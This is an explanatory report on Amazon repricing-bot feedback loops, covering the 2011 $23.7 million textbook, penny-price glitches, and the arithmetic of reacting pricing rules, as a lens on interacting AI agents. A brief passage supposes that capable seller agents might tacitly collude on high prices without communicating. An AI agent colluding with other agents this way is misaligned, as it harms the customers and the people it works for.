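# Repricing-bot feedback loops on Amazon and what they suggest about interacting AI agents

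## Automated repricing on Amazon and the question it raises

A repricer is software that changes a seller's listed price automatically, usually in response to rivals' prices. Independent businesses that sell through Amazon can get one free with a professional selling account or rent one from another firm. When two sellers of the same product both use repricers, each program reacts to the other's price, and the pair can arrive at prices that neither seller chose. In 2011 two repricers drove the price of a biology book to nearly $24 million. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the climb day by day in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. In 2014 a fault in a tool called RepricerExpress left goods on Amazon's British site on sale for as little as a penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Researchers who worry about how AI systems will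 behave when they interact now cite the book's price rise as an early, small example of the problem.

### One product page, many sellers

When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon puts all their offers on a single product page, as Amazon's *Maximize your sales potential with the Featured Offer (formerly the Buy Box)* explains. The default offer, known as the Buy Box, appears at the top with the "Buy Now" and "Add to Cart" buttons beside it. Amazon now calls it the Featured Offer, but sellers and researchers mostly use the old name. A customer who uses either button buys from whichever seller holds the Buy Box at that moment. Customers can still find the other offers on the page.

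Few shoppers look at offers outside the Buy Box. The Arizona Attorney General (2024) alleges in a consumer-fraud complaint against Amazon that nearly 98% of purchases on the site go through the Buy Box, and that Amazon designs its pages to obscure the alternatives. Amazon says that most customers who compare all the offers choose the featured one anyway. On either account, a seller without the Buy Box sells very little.

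Amazon chooses which offer to feature based on the price including delivery, the delivery speed, and the seller's record of customer service and of meeting delivery promises. Sellers can change a price in minutes, but a service record takes months to build and a warehouse takes longer, so from day to day they compete on price. Amazon sometimes features no offer, for instance when it considers every price too high. Customers can still find and buy the unfeatured offers, so an absurd price can stay on the page.

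### What a repricer does

A repricer repeatedly reads rivals' prices, applies a rule the seller has chosen, checks the result against the lowest and highest allowed prices, and posts the new price. Amazon supplies the price data through notifications that sellers' software can subscribe to. According to Amazon's *Notification Type Values*, a notification goes out whenever one of the top twenty offers on a product changes, the Buy Box passes to another seller, the Buy Box price changes, or the price at other retailers changes. Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* shows developers how to make their programs update prices in response.

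Most of the rules are short. Amazon's free repricer lets sellers set a price below, equal to or slightly above either the Buy Box price or the lowest price on the site. The gap can be a fixed amount or a percentage. Another kind of rule lowers the price when stock sits unsold, regardless of rivals' prices.

Suppose seller A offers a kettle at $19.90 and seller B offers the same kettle at $20.00. A's repricer is set to beat the lowest rival price by 10 cents, within limits of $15 and $30. B manually cuts the price to $19.00. A's repricer receives notice of the change, subtracts 10 cents, checks that $18.90 is within the limits, and posts it. If B does nothing more, the prices stay at $18.90 and $19.00.

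If B also uses a repricer, with the rule "match the lowest rival price" and a lower limit of $14, B's program matches A's $18.90. A's program then posts $18.80 to get back to 10 cents below B, and B's program matches that. The price keeps falling 10 cents at a time until both sellers reach $15.00, where A's lower limit blocks a cut to $14.90. This takes 79 price changes after A's first cut. Since Amazon's *Automate pricing* gives the usual delay as under 15 minutes per change, the whole descent fits into a day, without either seller changing a price by hand. The final price has little to do with the cut that started the descent. If B had cut by two dollars instead of one, both sellers would still have ended at $15.00, because that is A's lower limit.

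The floor is the lowest price a repricer may set, and the ceiling is the highest. Amazon's tool requires a floor but leaves the ceiling optional, probably because a price that is too low loses money on every sale, while one that is too high seems only to lose sales. This protects sellers better against a run of falling prices than a run of rising ones. For sellers who set no ceiling, Amazon's tool keeps prices from going "significantly higher than recent prices". That will stop a sudden jump, but whether it would stop a slow climb depends on how far back "recent" reaches, since recent prices climb too.

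A rule that keeps a price above a rival's can suit a seller with fast delivery and a good record, who can hope to win customers at a slightly higher price. The economists Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, reproduce an example from a commercial tool: stay 5 euros above the cheapest competitor, as long as the price covers cost plus 5 euros. The rule as they quote it sets a minimum price based on the seller's cost, but no maximum.

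Calzolari and Hanspach surveyed 185 repricers from 130 firms, some of which cost a few dozen euros a month. They relied on the vendors' descriptions and trial accounts, so they can report what vendors claim the products do but cannot confirm what the code does. They divide repricers mainly into fixed-rule ones, whose responses the user or programmer sets in advance, and self-learning ones. A self-learning repricer starts with a goal, such as profit or fast turnover of stock, and adjusts its behaviour based on past results. It may try a price just to learn how customers and rivals respond.

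Fixed-rule tools remain far more common in online retail, according to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a typical control panel, where the seller chooses how the tool responds when the offer holds the Buy Box, when it does not, and when the computed price passes a limit. Even the simplified panel that the researchers built for a laboratory market with only nine possible prices allowed 67,068 distinct pricing strategies. Two sellers who each pick a sensible strategy cannot easily know how the two will behave in combination.

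### Feedback loops and language-model agents

The two kettle sellers are in a feedback loop, a chain in which one agent's output changes another agent's input and, through it, the first agent's own input. B's program reads A's price and sets B's price, which A's program reads next. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, adds that such a loop can either amplify a disturbance or damp it. A loop is therefore not necessarily a fault. For example, a thermostat and a heater form one that keeps a room at a steady temperature.

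The word "agent" needs some care here, because it covers very different things. A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, that takes actions through tools, often with a record of past events. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe its operation as a cycle: the model plans a step towards its task, the surrounding software carries the step out, the outcome goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. They point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation run through cycles of their own. On that broad view a repricer is an agent too, and the comparison with a language-model agent is at least not a category mistake. (Reid and colleagues also warn that when they write that an agent "plans", they mean it produces outputs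 that people would associate with planning, and imply nothing about human-like understanding. The same caution applies to "goals" and "anticipation" below.)

A fixed-rule repricer and a language-model agent differ in what happens between reading their inputs and acting on them. The repricer always turns the same inputs into the same price, and nothing in it represents the price's purpose. A language-model agent may have instructions to earn a profit, notes on what its rival did last week, and enough general knowledge to work out that nobody will pay millions for a textbook. Hammond and colleagues describe this contrast using dynamical systems, the mathematics of quantities that change over time. When agents adapt, their strategies change along with their actions and surroundings, which they think leaves more room for instability than when strategies stay fixed.

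### The question

Are the Amazon spirals one case of a failure that any set of mutually reacting agents can suffer, or a product of crude rules?

Many writers assume that the Amazon case generalizes to other interacting algorithms. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses the 2011 book-pricing incident to teach students about "algorithmic collisions", because neither pricing algorithm accounted for the other, and goes straight from there to two self-driving cars that both swerve to avoid a crash and hit each other anyway. If these writers are right, the danger comes from how agents interact, and better agents would change how fast it develops and what form it takes but would not remove it.

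On the rival reading, the same fact about the two algorithms supports the opposite conclusion. If the trouble arose because the programs ignored each other, or ignored cost and demand, then an agent that considers these things should break the spiral early, and the book's price reflects missing price limits. Neither reading covers a third possibility, that capable agents might avoid this failure but fall into others because they can anticipate each other. For example, sellers' agents that can each foresee a price war might settle on high prices without communicating. The disagreement is therefore about how goals, memory and anticipation affect agents' behavior in a loop, which is partly an empirical question.

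It is also partly a matter of labels. Hammond and colleagues mention the 2011 book twice, once in a discussion of collusion, by which they mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and once as a simple example of a feedback loop. These are different diagnoses. Colluding sellers settle on a price that customers will still pay, and both gain from it; nobody gains from a price at which nothing sells. If one event can illustrate both, then calling some later event "another Amazon spiral" tells a reader very little. For that label to fit a later case, the case should pass three tests:

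1. Each agent's output is another agent's input.
2. No participant intends the result.
3. The result disappears when the agents stop reacting to each other.

The swerving cars do not clearly meet the requirement that each system's output become the other's input. If each car swerves once, before its sensors have registered the other's move, neither has responded to the other. This failure to coordinate is a real danger, but it has a different remedy, since a convention about which way to swerve would be enough. The cars would form a loop only if each kept correcting for the other's corrections, like two people trying to pass in a corridor.

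Intention is harder to judge, because software makes it less clear whose intention counts. It makes sense to consider what the people who chose or built the agents intended, including any goal they gave them. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of an e-commerce market, describes "resetting" strategies, in which repricers regularly raise prices to encourage competitors to follow. Prices that rise this way rise through mutual reaction, but the firms that developed the strategy wanted higher prices, so the outcome was intended and belongs in a different category.

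The requirement that the result disappear without mutual reaction matters most and is the hardest to check. In principle, one can test it by holding a rival's price fixed and seeing whether the strange price still appears. If it does, the cause lies inside a single agent or in a common fault, a defect that affects many agents at once because they share software. A hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues shows how the test can give different results for two parts of the same event. Many shopping agents watch a few insurers and switch their users to the cheapest. When one insurer cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once. The swamped insurer then raises its price, and the agents move on to the next. The first rush would happen even if no agent ever reacted to another's behaviour, because all of them follow the same price cut. The later switching depends on mutual reaction,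 because each new move responds to a price that the agents themselves have pushed up.

A result can pass all three tests without being harmful. In the kettle example, each program reacts to the other's price, neither seller wanted to end at $15.00, and the price stops falling if either program stops reacting. Yet the buyers got a cheaper kettle, and most economists would call what happened competition. Anyone who calls a result a failure has to say for whom, and the answer is different for a $15 kettle than for a power grid.

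Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the question. Incident reports show that a spiral happened, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the rules behind it from them, but they cannot show how common spirals are, because people report the ridiculous cases. Theory identifies the conditions under which reacting agents spiral, settle down or cycle, provided the agents behave as the model assumes. Marketplace data show what repricers do on ordinary days. The study of resetting strategies, for example, found that firms cut their prices by 16.93% after adopting repricing tools. Such data rarely include the rules themselves, so the cause of a pattern often remains unclear. In controlled experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time. Hillenbrand and colleagues could replay each participant's pricing algorithm against opponents it had never faced, which comes close to the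 counterfactual that the last of the three tests requires. But such experiments use simplified markets, in this case with two sellers and one unit of demand per period. Incidents outside retail, from stock trading to Wikipedia editing, are the most direct evidence on whether the pattern occurs in other settings at all.

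## The two Amazon incidents: a $23.7 million book and goods sold for a penny

### Two sellers and one book

In April 2011 a postdoctoral researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 classic of developmental biology. The book was out of print, but Amazon listed fifteen used copies, the cheapest at $35.54, and two new ones. A seller called profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for delivery for one new copy, and a seller called bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95 for the other.

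Eisen at first suspected a joke by a graduate student. But both sellers were real businesses, one with more than 8,000 customer ratings in the past year and the other with more than 125,000. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were now within $5,000 of each other. By the end of that day bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, exactly the same ratio as on the first day.

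Eisen kept watching and found the rest of the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore raised both prices by a combined multiplier of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Because this multiplier is greater than 1, each round added more dollars than the one before.

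The two factors fit the published prices closely. The values in the middle column below come from applying only those factors, in turn, to profnath's first price.

| Price change | Price by the two factors | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| profnath, first day | (starting point) | $1,730,045.91 |
| bordeebook, first day | $2,198,177 | $2,198,177.95 |
| profnath | $2,194,440 | none |
| bordeebook | $2,788,232 | nearly $2.8 million |
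| profnath | $2,783,492 | nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of bordeebook's |
| bordeebook, end of second day | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
| bordeebook, eight rounds later | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds, the calculated price differs from the peak price by $34, which rounding in the published factors easily explains. The calculation also corrects an error in the retellings. GOOD's *What do you call a thriving marketplace of robots buying nonexistent books* gives $2,198,177.95 as the book's price at the end of the episode, but that was bordeebook's price on the day Eisen started looking.

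Prices peaked on April 18. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is $106.23 times 1.270589, so bordeebook's rule was still running. It is harder to tell whether profnath's was. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), published on April 23, reported that prices were more or less back to normal, but that doesn't settle the question, because four more rounds would only have taken profnath's copy to about $275. Somebody may have changed profnath's rule, or may just have entered a new price and left the rule running.

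Running the factors backwards gives a rough estimate of when the climb began. If the sellers had started from prices like those of April 19 and repriced once a day, reaching the first day's prices would have taken about 41 rounds, which would put the start in late February. Nobody recorded the earlier prices, but the estimate suggests that two established booksellers' prices for the same book rose unchecked for some six weeks before a customer took an interest.

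### What Eisen saw and what he inferred

Eisen saw the prices and when they changed. He did not see any code, and his account includes nothing from either seller. His explanation of the prices is therefore inference, though some of it is very strong.

Software almost certainly set the prices, because no person would keep hitting the same ratio to six decimal places for over a week. The evidence that each seller's price depended on the other's is equally strong. When profnath's price fell by more than 99.999% on April 19, for reasons unrelated to bordeebook's rule, bordeebook's price fell in the same proportion. Eisen also concluded that neither program had a built-in check on the prices it produced, although either could have had a ceiling above $23.7 million, too high to be useful.

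Eisen thought profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him, since a seller who always charges 27% more than the only other seller of a new copy should sell nothing. One possible explanation was that bordeebook had far more positive feedback than most sellers, and some buyers might pay extra for a seller they trust, but Eisen thought this was risky to rely on. He preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book. It had seen profnath's listing, put up its own, and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit.

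Retellings often include this guess, and it may well be right, but the prices don't confirm it, because a trusted seller charging a premium would have produced the same figures. Other details have also become more specific in retellings. Eisen wrote that "somebody" eventually noticed the price, while The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names profnath. CNN, in the passage that January Magazine quotes, called the episode a robot price war, although prices normally go down in a price war.

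The growth doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because the combined multiplier is the same either way. But the explanation does matter for what a better agent would have done. If Eisen's guess is right, bordeebook's rule was ordinary cost-plus pricing, which adds a margin to what the item costs the seller. Its program would then have tracked cost faithfully, although people sometimes explain the spiral by saying that the programs ignored cost. But that cost was profnath's price, which was itself a response to bordeebook's, so it didn't tie the price to anything outside the loop. The fifteen used copies on the same page, starting at $35.54, could have done that, but neither rule appears to have used them. An agent that accounts for cost would therefore not automatically avoid the spiral. It would have to detect that its own price had pushed its cost up.

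The book meets all three tests for an Amazon-type spiral. Each seller's price was an input to the other's. It is very unlikely that either seller intended the result, since neither could profit from a price that nobody would pay. The climb also needed both sellers, because bordeebook's price would have stayed at $2,198,177.95 if profnath's had stayed at $1,730,045.91. The case is therefore an interaction failure, meaning that each program did what its owner had set it to do and the combination produced the bad result.

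The book incident was also harmless. Eisen reports no sale at any of the high prices, and readers could buy a used copy for $35.54. That price is from the first day, and Eisen mentions no later change. At most, the sellers lost a chance to sell one new copy at a sensible price.

### An hour of penny prices

The 2014 incident was much more expensive. At about 7 pm on Friday, December 12, at the height of the Christmas season, goods from sellers who used RepricerExpress began to appear on Amazon for a penny. The company's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, told sellers that it had fixed the original problem by 8 pm, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. Correcting the prices took longer. In emails to clients that night, collected by Channel 4 News, the company said at 9:33 pm that it was still looking for the cause, and at 11:08 pm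 that it was replacing the wrong prices with those sellers had originally imported. Early on Saturday, it reported that this was largely done.

Nobody has published a firm count of the goods affected. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* puts the number of sellers at around 2,000 and takes its headline figure from Feedvisor, a rival of RepricerExpress that had no reason to guess low. Those numbers imply more than 37,000 items per seller, which is a lot for the small family firms that feature in most of the news coverage. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* gives only "thousands of items", which is less precise but more likely to be right.

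Many of the early figures for sellers' losses mix stock that customers had ordered with stock that was actually shipped. The best documented case is the games retailer Go2Games. Its spokesperson, Jess Wright, said in Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* that it would have lost well over £350,000 of goods for £262 if every order had gone through. Amazon shipped 220 of the orders, containing goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. The confirmed loss was therefore about 3% of what had been at risk.

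Other sellers gave figures for their losses within days, while orders were still being cancelled. Judith Blackford of the children's clothing shop Kiddymania put her loss at about £20,000 (City A.M., *Amazon glitch sparks sales bonanza for 1p items*). Richard Burri of the American firm Pens and Leather had potentially lost stock worth $80,000 (City A.M., *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch*). One merchant told customers that more than 10,000 units, worth £100,000, had sold for under £100 in total and that the business would close. Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of orders, but the final total of sellers' losses is unknown.

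Sellers' losses depended largely on who shipped their goods. Sellers who shipped their own could spot the penny orders and cancel them, but those who paid Amazon to store and send their stock often could not, because its warehouses sent out goods overnight without anyone checking the prices. The law firm Edwin Coe wrote in *Amazon sellers seek recovery of financial losses after glitch* that Amazon still appeared to be dispatching penny orders on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours after the first reports.

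Cancelling orders also hurt sellers, because Amazon scores them on cancellations and customer feedback. Stuart Cameron, who sold cosmetics, told Business Insider that his account had gone from "100% excellent" to poor within hours. EcommerceBytes reported that some sellers lost the Buy Box because of bad reviews from customers whose bargains never arrived. One wrong price passed from the repricer to the product page and then to the warehouse, and angry customers carried its effects into the seller ratings. Each system processed it as valid, and the error moved through this chain of automated systems mostly in one direction.

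The minimum prices sellers had set in RepricerExpress should have prevented the incident, but as Practical Ecommerce put it, "Somehow, this safeguard was ignored." Amazon also had an alert for suspicious prices, but sellers could switch it off, and Doherty urged them afterwards to leave it on. The week before the incident, Amazon had told British sellers that from January 14, 2015 they could no longer opt out of its price-error checks for their whole stock. They would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product with Amazon, or accept that Amazon would take down any listing whose price looked like a mistake. Because these limits are set outside the repricer, a fault in the repricer cannot remove them.

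### A loop or a fault?

Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the penny prices to "a self-reinforcing loop". If so, repricers would have kept undercutting each other with nothing to stop them, the reverse of the loop that drove up the book's price. Fortune names no source for the explanation, and RepricerExpress had not responded to its request for comment.

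The company's own statements suggest a different cause. Doherty's full statement, printed by ChannelX (2014), refers to a problem with RepricerExpress that "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon". In emails to clients, the company called this an issue with its own software. Neither description mentions rivals' prices, but neither explains what went wrong inside the software, and by Sunday the company had still not told clients that it had found the cause.

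Suppose two sellers start at £30 and take turns undercutting each other by 1%. The price reaches a penny after *n* cuts, where 30 × 0.99ⁿ = 0.01. This gives *n* = ln 3,000 / −ln 0.99, or about 797 cuts. To make that many cuts in an hour, the sellers' programs would have to react every four and a half seconds. At 15 minutes per change, the upper end of what Amazon now quotes for its own tool, the fall would take more than eight days.

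Rounding makes a 1% rule look even less likely. Below 50p, a cut of 1% is less than half a penny, so a program that rounds to the nearest penny could not lower the price any further. If the programs always cut by at least a penny, they would need about 440 cuts, or one every eight seconds.

Larger cuts would have brought the price down faster, in 76 steps if each cut was 10%, or in only 12, one every five minutes, if each program set its price at half the other's. Two sellers using the same tool might also have reacted to each other inside the company's own servers, without waiting for Amazon, though no account of the incident describes this. The arithmetic therefore rules out small undercuts at ordinary speeds, but not larger or faster ones.

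The missing floors matter more. A downward loop stops when it reaches a seller's floor, as the two kettle sellers' did at $15.00. For prices to reach a penny, the floors of a great many sellers had to fail in the same hour, and undercutting can't make a floor fail. So even on Fortune's account, a defect in the shared software must have come first. Once the floors were gone, either a loop or a program sending the wrong price could have brought prices down.

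A spiral that works through the prices on Amazon's pages should also affect sellers who use other firms' repricers. It should drag down anyone who competes for the same products, at least as far as their price floors. But Feedvisor's marketing director, Shmuli Goldberg, told EcommerceBytes that the incident had not affected Feedvisor's customers. Goldberg spoke for a competitor and had good reason to say so, but the sellers who appear in the press were RepricerExpress clients too. One of them wrote in a comment under ChannelX's report that only a section of the firm's stock had dropped to a penny, mainly on Amazon's German site. That could fit either explanation, because a loop might have spared products that had no automated rival, and a faulty batch of updates might have covered only some of the stock.

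The penny prices probably came from a fault the sellers shared, though the precise defect is undetermined. The only evidence that the sellers' programs drove each other's prices down is one unsourced sentence.

### Cases with a known cause

Other repricing firms have explained their failures in more detail, and their accounts make a common fault in 2014 easier to believe. On July 17, 2012, goods sold by clients of the repricing tool Appeagle dropped to one cent on Amazon and another marketplace, Buy.com. The company's chief marketing officer, Zee Mehler, told Digital Commerce 360 that it had pushed out an update too quickly. The update had left about 5% of its clients, fewer than 100, without proper minimum and maximum prices. The penny prices lasted about 15 minutes, during which some of the affected sellers' competitors ordered the goods by the dozen.

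A 2018 failure at Informed Repricer shows that a price can fall step by step without a second agent. The company's analysis, reproduced in Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), traces the failure to a small change meant to prevent database timeouts. The change left the seller's identity blank when the program looked up who held the Buy Box. The program therefore treated sellers who already held the Buy Box as if they did not, and cut their prices to win it. It repeated this error at each check until the price reached the seller's minimum. The failure affected around 200 users, and engineers deployed two unsuccessful patches before they found the cause.

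From the outside, this would have looked just like a price war. Holding the rivals' prices fixed would have revealed the difference, because the faulty program would have kept cutting its price even if no rival changed theirs. Unlike in 2014, the price floors worked, so nothing sold for less than the lowest price its seller had agreed to accept.

The shared part can also be data. In an undated thread on Amazon's British seller forum, *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, begun by Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf, users of different repricers describe the same sudden price drop. They say Amazon's data feed had started to show a £4.49 delivery charge on goods that came with free delivery. The repricers took £4.49 off the item price to compensate, so the sellers were £4.49 short on every sale, which was most of the price of cheap goods. At least two tools were involved, Informed and Repricer.com,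 the new name of RepricerExpress.

That diagnosis comes from the sellers and from what their software suppliers told them, and the thread contains no explanation from Amazon. One seller's workaround was to add £4.49 to every minimum price, which suggests that the program had been checking the minimum against the price plus delivery. If so, an item priced at £3.51 with a fictitious £4.49 delivery charge would pass a minimum of £8.00, and the minimum would not protect the seller because the customer would really pay only £3.51.

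Common faults and interaction failures need different fixes and different tests. Appeagle and Informed could fix their faults for every client at once by correcting their own code. Neither program in the book's price spiral had a bug, so the remedy was a price ceiling or a different rule for at least one of the two sellers. A firm can find a blank seller identity by running its program alone, and Informed added an automated test for that. Profnath's program would have passed any such test, because it was meant to charge slightly less than a rival.

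### Other odd prices on Amazon

*How Bots Seized Control of My Pricing Strategy*, by the software engineer Carlos Bueno, describes a milder case from 2012. Bueno had published a children's book about computer science, *Lauren Ipsum*, at $14.95, and Amazon printed each copy to order. Then a reseller listed the book for $55.63, though it could hardly have had a copy in stock. More resellers followed and undercut each other until some were below the retail price, apparently hoping to make up the difference on delivery charges. Amazon then cut its own price by 28%, to $10.76. Bueno's royalty stayed the same because Amazon absorbed the discount.

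Bueno concluded that several independent programs jointly set the book's price. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than Eisen's. There is no series of prices with a constant ratio, so nobody can work out the pricing rules, and Bueno inferred that the resellers were bots from their behaviour. GOOD, which interviewed him, describes Amazon's cut as an automatic match to the resellers' prices. If the resellers did not respond to Amazon, then Amazon was following them and there was no loop between them. The case lends some support to Eisen's guess about bordeebook, since it shows other sellers offering books they almost certainly did not have.

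It also shows how quickly observers are left guessing at sellers' intentions. Bueno and his friends wondered, without evidence, whether the strange listings were a way to launder money from stolen credit cards, with one conspirator buying from another at an inflated price. A price set for that purpose would be deliberate, however absurd it looked.

A high price is therefore not enough to identify a spiral. In 2018 the romance author Deborah Macgillivray found a copy of her 2009 novel *One Snowy Knight* on Amazon for $2,630.52. The New York Times reporter David Streitfeld, in *Amazon's Curious Case of the $2,630.52 Used Paperback*, presents the listing as an example of merchants who deliberately mark books up "to the moon". A seller can do that without reacting to a rival's price.

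People can also exploit the way repricing bots react. Eisen and the people he talked to soon began thinking about how one could use the ability to predict a competitor's price to the fifth digit. One trader seems to have found a way to exploit rivals' repricing, according to a ChannelX reader who recounts the trader's call to a BBC radio programme. The trader, who had about 1,000 products and no repricer, would lower a price on purpose, wait while rivals' software followed and their stock sold out at thin margins, and then raise the price again. The story is second-hand, but the method only requires rivals' software to follow the lowest price. The rivals' programs react as designed and their owners lose money, but the trader intends this outcome, so the case fails the test that nobody intends the result.

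Of these reports, only Eisen's contains enough consecutive prices to work out both sellers' rules. Eisen thought it impossible that his lab had stumbled on the only example, which is a reasonable guess but isn't based on a count. Goods priced at a penny sell within minutes and their owners complain loudly, but an overpriced book can stay listed for weeks without costing anyone money. Finding out how often repricers spiral would require tracking many listings chosen before anything odd had happened to them.

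## The mathematics of fixed pricing rules that react to each other

Anyone who knows two fixed pricing rules and the starting prices can calculate every later price. Take the two booksellers of 2011. Write *p* for profnath's price and *q* for bordeebook's, and let *a* = 0.9983 and *b* = 1.270589 be the factors that Eisen recovered. With a dash for a new price, one round of reactions is

*p*′ = *a* · *q*

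*q*′ = *b* · *p*′ = *ab* · *q*

Each round multiplies bordeebook's price by the combined multiplier *ab*, so *n* rounds multiply it by (*ab*)ⁿ. Prices rise if *ab* is greater than 1. Here *ab* is 1.2684, so with one round a day, prices doubled every ln 2 / ln 1.2684 ≈ 2.9 days.

A markup far smaller than 27% would have had the same effect. Against a rival who undercuts by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.1703% makes *ab* greater than 1. With a markup of 0.2%, the price would take more than six years of daily rounds to double, and the book would probably have sold before then.

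Resetting the prices does not stop them from climbing again if the rules stay the same. Starting from bordeebook's April 19 price of $134.97, the old rules would have brought the price back to its peak in about 51 rounds, around June 9.

Logarithms show what is wrong with such rules more clearly:

ln *q*′ = ln *q* + ln(*ab*)

Every round adds 0.2378 to the logarithm of the price, whether the price is $100 or $10 million, so nothing in the loop brings an absurd price back down. A smaller multiplier would not fix this. If both sellers undercut by 0.17%, prices halve every 204 rounds and fall toward zero. If *ab* is exactly 1, prices stay where they are, and a typing error that doubles one price permanently doubles both.

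Rules that use fixed amounts have the same defect but raise prices much more slowly. On April 19, bordeebook's markup was $28.74, and an undercut of 0.17% was 23 cents. If the two programs had added and subtracted those amounts instead of percentages, each round would have raised the price by $28.51, and reaching $23.7 million would have taken over 2,000 years.

### What an anchor changes

An anchor is anything that ties a price to something outside the loop, such as cost, demand or a reference price. Suppose each seller gives a weight *w* to the price its old rule would set and the remaining weight to an anchor of $100. If the sellers average the logarithms of the two prices, profnath's rule becomes

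ln *p*′ = *w* · ln(*aq*) + (1 − *w*) · ln 100

and bordeebook's is the same with *b* and *p*′. To find where prices come to rest, write *x* for ln(*p*/100) and *y* for ln(*q*/100). With *w* = 0.8, the resting point satisfies *x* = 0.8(*y* + ln *a*) and *y* = 0.8(*x* + ln *b*), which gives *x* = 0.422 and *y* = 0.529, or about $152 for profnath and $170 for bordeebook. The factors are the ones that produced the $23.7 million book. Each round now shrinks the distance to the resting point, in logarithms, to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of what it was. Even from $1,730,045.91, profnath's price would come within 1% of its resting point in 16 rounds.

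The result depends on how the sellers average and on how much weight the anchor gets.

| Weight on the rival | Resting prices, averaging logarithms | Resting prices, averaging dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $152 and $170 | $191 and $214 |
| 0.85 | $186 and $207 | $332 and $373 |
| 0.90 | $275 and $309 | none, prices climb |
| 0.99 | $12.2 million and $13.7 million | none, prices climb |
| 1.00 | none, prices climb | none, prices climb |

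When the sellers average dollars, a $100 anchor adds the same few dollars however high the price has gone, so a large enough markup overwhelms it. Prices settle only if *w*² · *ab* is below 1, which here means a weight on the rival of less than 0.888. When the sellers average logarithms, the anchor's pull grows with the distance, so prices settle if the anchor has any weight at all. But they can settle far above the anchor. With a weight of 0.99 on the rival, both prices are stable at more than $12 million.

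In general, prices settle if a full round of reactions shrinks any small disturbance. Suppose that seller A moves its price by *e* percent when B's price moves by 1%, and B moves its price by *f* percent when A's moves by 1%. Prices near a resting point return to it if *e* × *f* is between −1 and 1, and move away from it if the product is below −1 or above 1. If each seller sets its price at a fixed percentage of the other's, *e* and *f* both equal 1 whatever the percentages, so the product is exactly on the borderline.

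The anchor must lie outside the loop. Bordeebook's presumed cost was profnath's price, so it lay inside. A reference to recent prices has the same weakness. Suppose the sellers average the logarithms of prices and give the 20% weight to their own prices from thirty rounds earlier instead of to $100. The climb then slows from 27% a round to about 1.5%, with prices doubling about every 47 rounds, but it never stops. Amazon's "recent prices" safeguard could fail this way if it relies on the sellers' own history.

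### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling stops a climb because a seller who has reached it no longer reacts to further rises, which makes the product of the two reactions zero. One seller's ceiling is enough to hold both prices. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, its price would have stopped there and bordeebook's would have stopped at $254.12. If bordeebook had set the $200 maximum instead, profnath's price would have stopped at $199.66. Either way, the prices end at or near the limit, so a $10,000 ceiling chosen as a formality would have let the book's price rise to about $10,000.

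With both a floor and a ceiling in place, prices must eventually either stop moving or repeat in a cycle, as Lamba and Zhuk (2022) point out in *Pricing with algorithms* for two sellers whose rules depend only on each other's current price. Prices come in whole cents, so there are finitely many price pairs between the limits, and some pair must eventually come up a second time. Because fixed rules always turn the same pair into the same next pair, the prices then repeat the same sequence forever.

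Which of the two happens depends on the combination of rules, and there are many combinations. A rule in this model assigns one response to each price the rival might charge, so there are 27 possible rules with three prices and 256 with four. Lamba and Zhuk exclude cycles by assumption in their main analysis to keep it manageable.

Changing one setting can make prices cycle instead of settling. Two sellers who undercut each other by a penny lower their prices one cent at a time until they reach a floor and stay there, as the kettle sellers did at $15.00. Suppose instead that kettle seller A's program returns to $20.00 whenever the computed price falls below $15.00, while B's program still matches A's price. A jumps to $20.00, B follows, and both prices fall again in steps of 10 cents. One cycle takes 102 price changes, which at 15 minutes each is 25.5 hours.

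### Delay

If pricing rules are linear and a higher price from one seller never leads another to lower its own, delays in reacting affect how fast prices settle but not whether they do. *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2014) proves this even for delays that vary and grow without limit, as long as old information eventually drops out of use.

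The sellers who averaged prices in dollars, with a weight of 0.8 on the rival's price, would therefore end at $191 and $214 whether their programs reacted within a minute or a week. Slower programs would likewise have only delayed the book's rise to $23.7 million.

Delay matters when a program corrects an error using old data. Suppose a seller aims to stay a set distance below a rival, finds its price $10 too high, and removes 80% of the error in each round. With current data, the error shrinks to $2.00, then $0.40, then $0.08. If the data is two rounds old, the program keeps cutting after the price has passed the target. The price then swings back and forth by growing amounts, peaking at $15.60 too low, then $21.52 too high, then $32.00 too low.

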